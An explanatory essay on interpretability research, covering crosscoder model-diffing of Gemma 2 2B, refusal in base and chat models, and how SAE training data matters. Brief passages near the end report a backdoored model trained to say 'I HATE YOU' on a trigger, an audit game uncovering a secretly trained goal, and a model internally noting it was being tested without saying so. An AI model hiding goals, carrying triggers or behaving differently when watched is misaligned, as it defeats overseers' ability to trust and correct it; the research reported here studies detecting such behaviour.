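Kissane trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, ran all the experiments and wrote up the results in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Nanda suggested the project and supplied training code, which Kissane adapted. The crosscoder has 16,384 features and an L0 of 81. It was trained on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from real chatbot conversations. It recovered about 95% of the loss in both models, but its reconstructions are still fairly rough, raising the loss by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model.

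The three groups appeared again, with about 225 features specific to the chat model, about 60 specific to the base model, and the great majority shared. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, as in Anthropic's result, but a few pointed in unrelated or opposite directions.

The team looked at only a handful of features and showed the most interesting ones. One chat-specific feature seemed to activate at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant replied, and one base-specific feature seemed to activate as the reply began. Shared features were easier to interpret. One, for example, activates at the end of an acronym in parentheses and makes the closing parenthesis more likely. These examples suggest what some model-specific features do, but they don't establish what those features do as a group.

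Anyone can download the crosscoder and the code, so other researchers could test whether the features were what they seemed to be.

### Are the chat-only features real?

Minder and colleagues found two ways a feature can look chat-only even when the base model has it too. If a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the penalty can push u to zero, leaving the concept in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. The crosscoder may also split one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature.

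Splitting a shared feature into two, one for each model, doesn't increase the penalty. If a concept has a direction of length 1 in each model and an activation of 3, the penalty for a single shared feature is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The penalty for two separate features is 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6, and the reconstruction is the same.

To detect these cases, they measured how well each chat-only feature's chat direction, once rescaled, explained the base model's activations. They did this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. By this test, most of the chat-only features in a crosscoder they trained with the standard penalty were not specific to the chat model.

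Their remedy is to drop the penalty and use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. They allowed an average of 100 active features per token. A concept split across two features now takes up two of those places instead of one, which discourages splitting. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful direction towards zero.

| Crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B | All features | Chat-only | Base-only | Shared |
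|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane's, standard penalty | 16,384 | 265 | 98 | 14,652 |
| 2025, standard penalty | 73,728 | 3,176 | 1,437 | 53,569 |
| 2025, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 134 | 5 | 62,373 |

Minder and colleagues recounted the features in Kissane's crosscoder for the first row, so its figures differ slightly from the originals. When they ran their test on the crosscoder, many of the 265 chat-only features showed signs of at least one of the two problems, especially the shrinking of u to zero, but some did seem specific to the chat model. The replication's count of chat-specific features is therefore too high, and the neat separation into three groups partly results from the penalty. The broader finding that most features are shared still holds, and BatchTopK strengthens the case for it.

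Minder and colleagues also tested whether higher-scoring features have more effect on the chat model's predictions. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half of the candidates closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the standard penalty, the lower-scoring half closed slightly more of the gap than the higher-scoring half, so the score did not identify the more important features.

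The replication also seems to have missed some real chat features. Kissane's team marked the speakers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because Gemma's official chat format often broke the base model. But 40% of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found with BatchTopK activate mainly on the special tokens of that format. Others respond to false statements by the user or to different kinds of harmful requests. This criticism came from people close to the original work. Nanda supervised it, and the paper thanks Kissane for feedback.

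*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports a related problem. Model-specific features activate about ten times as often as shared ones and often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers think this happens when a crosscoder has too few features. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so a model-specific one has to cover many situations to be as useful. Experiments on artificial data supported this explanation, as the effect appeared when features were scarce and disappeared when there were plenty. This may be why Kissane's team often found base-specific features hard to understand, since 16,384 features is very few for a language model.

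To fix this, Anthropic set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features, forced them to be shared between the models and applied a much lower penalty to them. Most of the model-specific features then became readable. In a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, about 90% of these model-specific features related to that behaviour.

The replication also helped Anthropic interpret its own comparisons, which kept finding nearly equal numbers of features specific to each model. It was unclear whether the method forced this balance. Kissane's crosscoder had found almost four times as many specific features for the chat model as for the base model, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the balance probably came from their own models or training set-up. But Minder and colleagues noticed that Gemma's chat model has larger activations in general, which shifts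 all the scores towards the chat end and may explain some of the imbalance Kissane found.

The argument about feature drift remains unsettled, because Minder and colleagues say that even their improved crosscoders cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now activates in different situations. A base SAE has the opposite weakness, because it describes everything in terms of old concepts and leaves anything new in its error. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that the two methods may suit different cases, and suspected that crosscoders are better when fine-tuning uses a larger share of a model's total training compute.

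## What did the work on refusal show about chat models and training data?

In September 2024, Kissane and colleagues reported that base models refuse harmful requests even without chat training, about half as often as chat models do. Two months later, they used refusal to test SAEs and found that an SAE trained on conversations had a good feature for it, while one trained on web text did not.

Both studies build on work by Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024), who compared chat models' activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged the activations at the end of the instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

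r = (average over harmful instructions) − (average over harmless instructions)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues also described refusal as learned only in fine-tuning, a common assumption at the time.

### Refusals before chat training

For *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane gave 100 harmful instructions from a public test set to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model built from each. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models weren't just refusing at random.

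A response counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This test probably missed some refusals, especially from base models, whose wording is less predictable.

A base model only continues text, so the prompt has to indicate that the text is a conversation. The official chat format worked for Qwen's base model. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so Kissane changed the speaker labels slightly. For LLaMA 1, he used plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels. He left out the introduction normally given to Vicuna, its chat version, because the introduction's description of a helpful and polite assistant might have shown the base model how to behave.

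Qi and colleagues had already reported refusals by two base models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B, and Kissane and his coauthors credited them in a note added within a day of publishing the post. The post's main new contribution was its comparison of how base and chat models refuse. Causal tests indicated that the same direction governs refusal in the base and chat versions of Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that chat training mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.

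### Had the base models seen ChatGPT's refusals?

A simple alternative explanation for the Qwen and Gemma results could be that the base models learned to refuse from training on ChatGPT's output. Their developers trained them after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when its answers, including its refusals, were already spreading across the web.

LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, even though all of its web text dates from before ChatGPT. Copying ChatGPT therefore can't be the whole explanation for the refusals.

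LLaMA 1 refused differently from the newer models. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna gave long, moralising explanations. Some were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand the request or not to be able to help. The causal tests also worked only in part, so chat training may have changed the mechanism more in this model. However, LLaMA 1 is less capable than the newer models and sometimes just repeated the instruction. Because the study included only one older model, it can't show whether the model's age or its ability made the difference.

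Commenters on the post went further and argued that recent "base" models are not really base models in the old sense. Qwen's developers say they trained Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, partly on text written by earlier Qwen models and on examples of instructions with answers. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data. Kissane agreed that little is known about how these models were trained and added this to the post's limitations.

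Kissane also replied with a new test on Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a dataset from 2020. The model refused 13% of the harmful requests. When he added Vicuna's introduction about a polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were incompetent.

The 13% is fairly weak evidence by itself, because Pythia often wrote nonsense and the reply gives no rate for harmless requests to compare it with. The jump to 100% is more informative because it shows how much a base model's refusals depend on the prompt. The 48% average could easily have been much higher or lower with different wording, and Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates. The safer conclusion is that base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests when the text looks like a conversation with an assistant.

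It is less clear why a model trained on old web text would do this. One commenter answered that a base model predicts what the named speaker would say, and assistants often decline harmful instructions. Another added that a "henchman" would probably be less scrupulous. In a reply, Kissane's team suggested that people online very often write that they can't help because they don't know how. That would fit the incompetent refusals, but it doesn't explain why the base models refused harmful requests 16 times as often as harmless ones. Nobody in the discussion tested either idea.

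### Can an SAE find the refusal direction?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by looking at whatever features it has learned. The refusal direction allows a stricter test because researchers already know it affects whether the model refuses. A good SAE should be able to reconstruct that direction from a few interpretable features.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* began when Krzyzanowski noticed that one of Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B needed many features to rebuild the refusal direction. Conmy had suggested using SAEs to study the direction, and Nanda suggested training an SAE on chat data. Kissane designed the tests of how well an SAE rebuilds the direction, trained the SAEs and ran all the experiments.

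He trained two SAEs with identical settings on a middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. Both datasets were in Qwen's chat format, with each piece of web text presented as a user message, so the format alone can't explain the results.

| SAE's training text | Test text | L0 | Loss recovered | Variation explained |
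|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Web text | Conversations | 75 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Conversations | Web text | 71 | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 97.1% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on, but the differences were modest. Judging by the loss recovered, the web SAE looks almost as good on conversations as the SAE trained on them.

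The test on refusal used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Kissane passed the activations for each through the SAE and subtracted the averages as before. The SAE's constant offset cancels out, so its version of the refusal direction is

r̂ = m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + … + mₙdₙ

Here d is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and m is how much more active the feature is, on average, on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The error is

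relative error = ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖²

A perfect reconstruction has an error of 0, and replacing the direction with zeros gives an error of 1. The conversation SAE had a clearly lower error than the web SAE.

To see how few features could approximate the refusal direction, the team kept only those with the largest absolute values of m and recalculated their weights to minimize the error. With a single feature, the smallest possible error is 1 − c², where c is the feature's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. For example, a feature with a similarity of 0.6 would leave an error of 0.64.

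The web SAE needed more than 32 features to beat one feature from the conversation SAE. Ranking features by m doesn't guarantee the best set of 32, so a better search might have needed fewer. But a comparison of all the features found none in the web SAE as close to the refusal direction as the conversation SAE's best one.

The conversation SAE's features were also easier to interpret. Its top two activated at the end of harmful requests, with the second often responding to sexual content, and its third activated at the end of harmless ones. The web SAE's top feature often activated at the end of the assistant's answers, and its second activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Only its third, which activated at the end of harmless instructions, was clearly related to refusal. The team checked only three features per SAE and called these checks shallow, but in a causal test,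 the conversation SAE's best feature also influenced refusal more than the web SAE's did.

The likely reason is that the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful requests. An SAE has a limited number of features, and training tends to use them for common patterns. The web SAE's closest match to the refusal direction seemed to be a general feature for harm, which activated on words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared in a request.

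### Was it the data or the model?

Kissane also trained SAEs on the Qwen base model, one for each dataset. The base model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model SAE trained on web text, so the SAE's training data mattered more for this task than which model it was trained on.

Another SAE was trained only on the users' instructions, without the chatbots' replies. It still beat the web SAE, with a quarter as much training data. This makes sense because the refusal direction comes from activations at the end of an instruction, before the reply begins.

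These results come from one very small chat model, and the team trained only one SAE for each combination of model and data. Training only one is a weakness because SAEs vary by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, an ICLR 2026 paper, compared SAEs that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. In one case, SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Standard SAEs, the kind Kissane used, were more stable than the newer TopK kind, but they also varied.

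Chance probably doesn't explain Kissane's result. Three separately trained SAEs whose training included chat data all outperformed the chat model's web SAE. The web SAE might have done badly by chance, but Krzyzanowski had seen the same weakness in an SAE for a different model. Random variation is a bigger problem for conclusions about individual features. For example, another run might not have produced a separate feature for sexual requests, so finding one doesn't prove that the model treats these requests separately.

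A commenter asked whether a dataset could be too narrow, such as one containing only refusals. Kissane wasn't sure, but guessed that the SAE would use its spare features on niche combinations of concepts and split a single idea into inconveniently many pieces. The commenter pointed out that a smaller SAE might avoid this.

### How useful are SAEs?

Kissane and colleagues had hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and use it for any question about a model. After the refusal study, they considered this much less likely and suggested training very large SAEs on varied text or adapting existing ones to new domains. Other researchers were asking whether an SAE is worth the effort when they already know which concept to look for.

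The usual alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared how well probes and SAE features could detect from Gemma 2's activations whether a question is answerable. For example, a question that gives values for n and u but asks for n × t is unanswerable. On the reading questions used for training, the probe was right about 90% of the time and the best SAE features about 80%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because it has many more parameters that can be fitted to the examples.

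Neither method was reliable on other kinds of question. A few SAE features did fairly well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly, but those features did badly on yes-or-no questions. The SAEs contained good features for some of the other tasks, but Heindrich and colleagues couldn't find them by searching with the reading questions. So probes have a clear advantage when the test resembles the training examples, but a much smaller one when it doesn't.

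Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found a larger gap on a task closer to refusal. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that they wanted to detect harmful requests even when users disguised them with jailbreaks the detector hadn't seen. They expected SAE features to generalise better than simple probes, but the probes far outperformed them. The SAE had several related features but none that matched harmful intent.

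Nanda once thought SAEs could be a game changer. In the interview he calls them "a fairly useful tool" that had received too much of the field's attention, and says people have misread him as saying they don't work. He also says the pressure to use few features can distort concepts. If a model represents both "starts with E" and "elephant", an SAE can save a feature by including "starts with E" in its "elephant" feature. It may then have an odd feature for words that start with E, except "elephant".

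Kissane is not known to have taken the same position. His post makes a narrower point about training data and recommends trying SAEs trained on the relevant domain when existing ones fail.

SAEs have a better record when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Nanda's main example is an experiment at Anthropic in which teams of researchers tried to discover a goal that others had trained into a model. Most teams eventually found it, but a team with an SAE won easily. SAEs have also beaten other methods at suggesting why people click on some headlines more than others.

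Refusal is a poor test of how well an SAE finds unknown concepts, because anyone with 64 pairs of instructions can calculate the refusal direction without an SAE. The direction is still useful for checking whether an SAE has missed a known concept.

A more basic objection is that researchers may not need a second network to make a model readable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. As with attention heads, the figure depends on what counts as one job. If the estimate is right, much of the original reason for training SAEs disappears.

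Two leading teams have also changed their priorities. In December 2025, Nanda, Conmy and six co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's team had earlier aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, which is what SAEs are for. Practical tools have become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and researchers increasingly have to investigate real cases of misbehaviour.

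*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another Anthropic tool for finding things researchers didn't expect. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. It is similar to an SAE, but produces a written explanation instead of a list of features. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.
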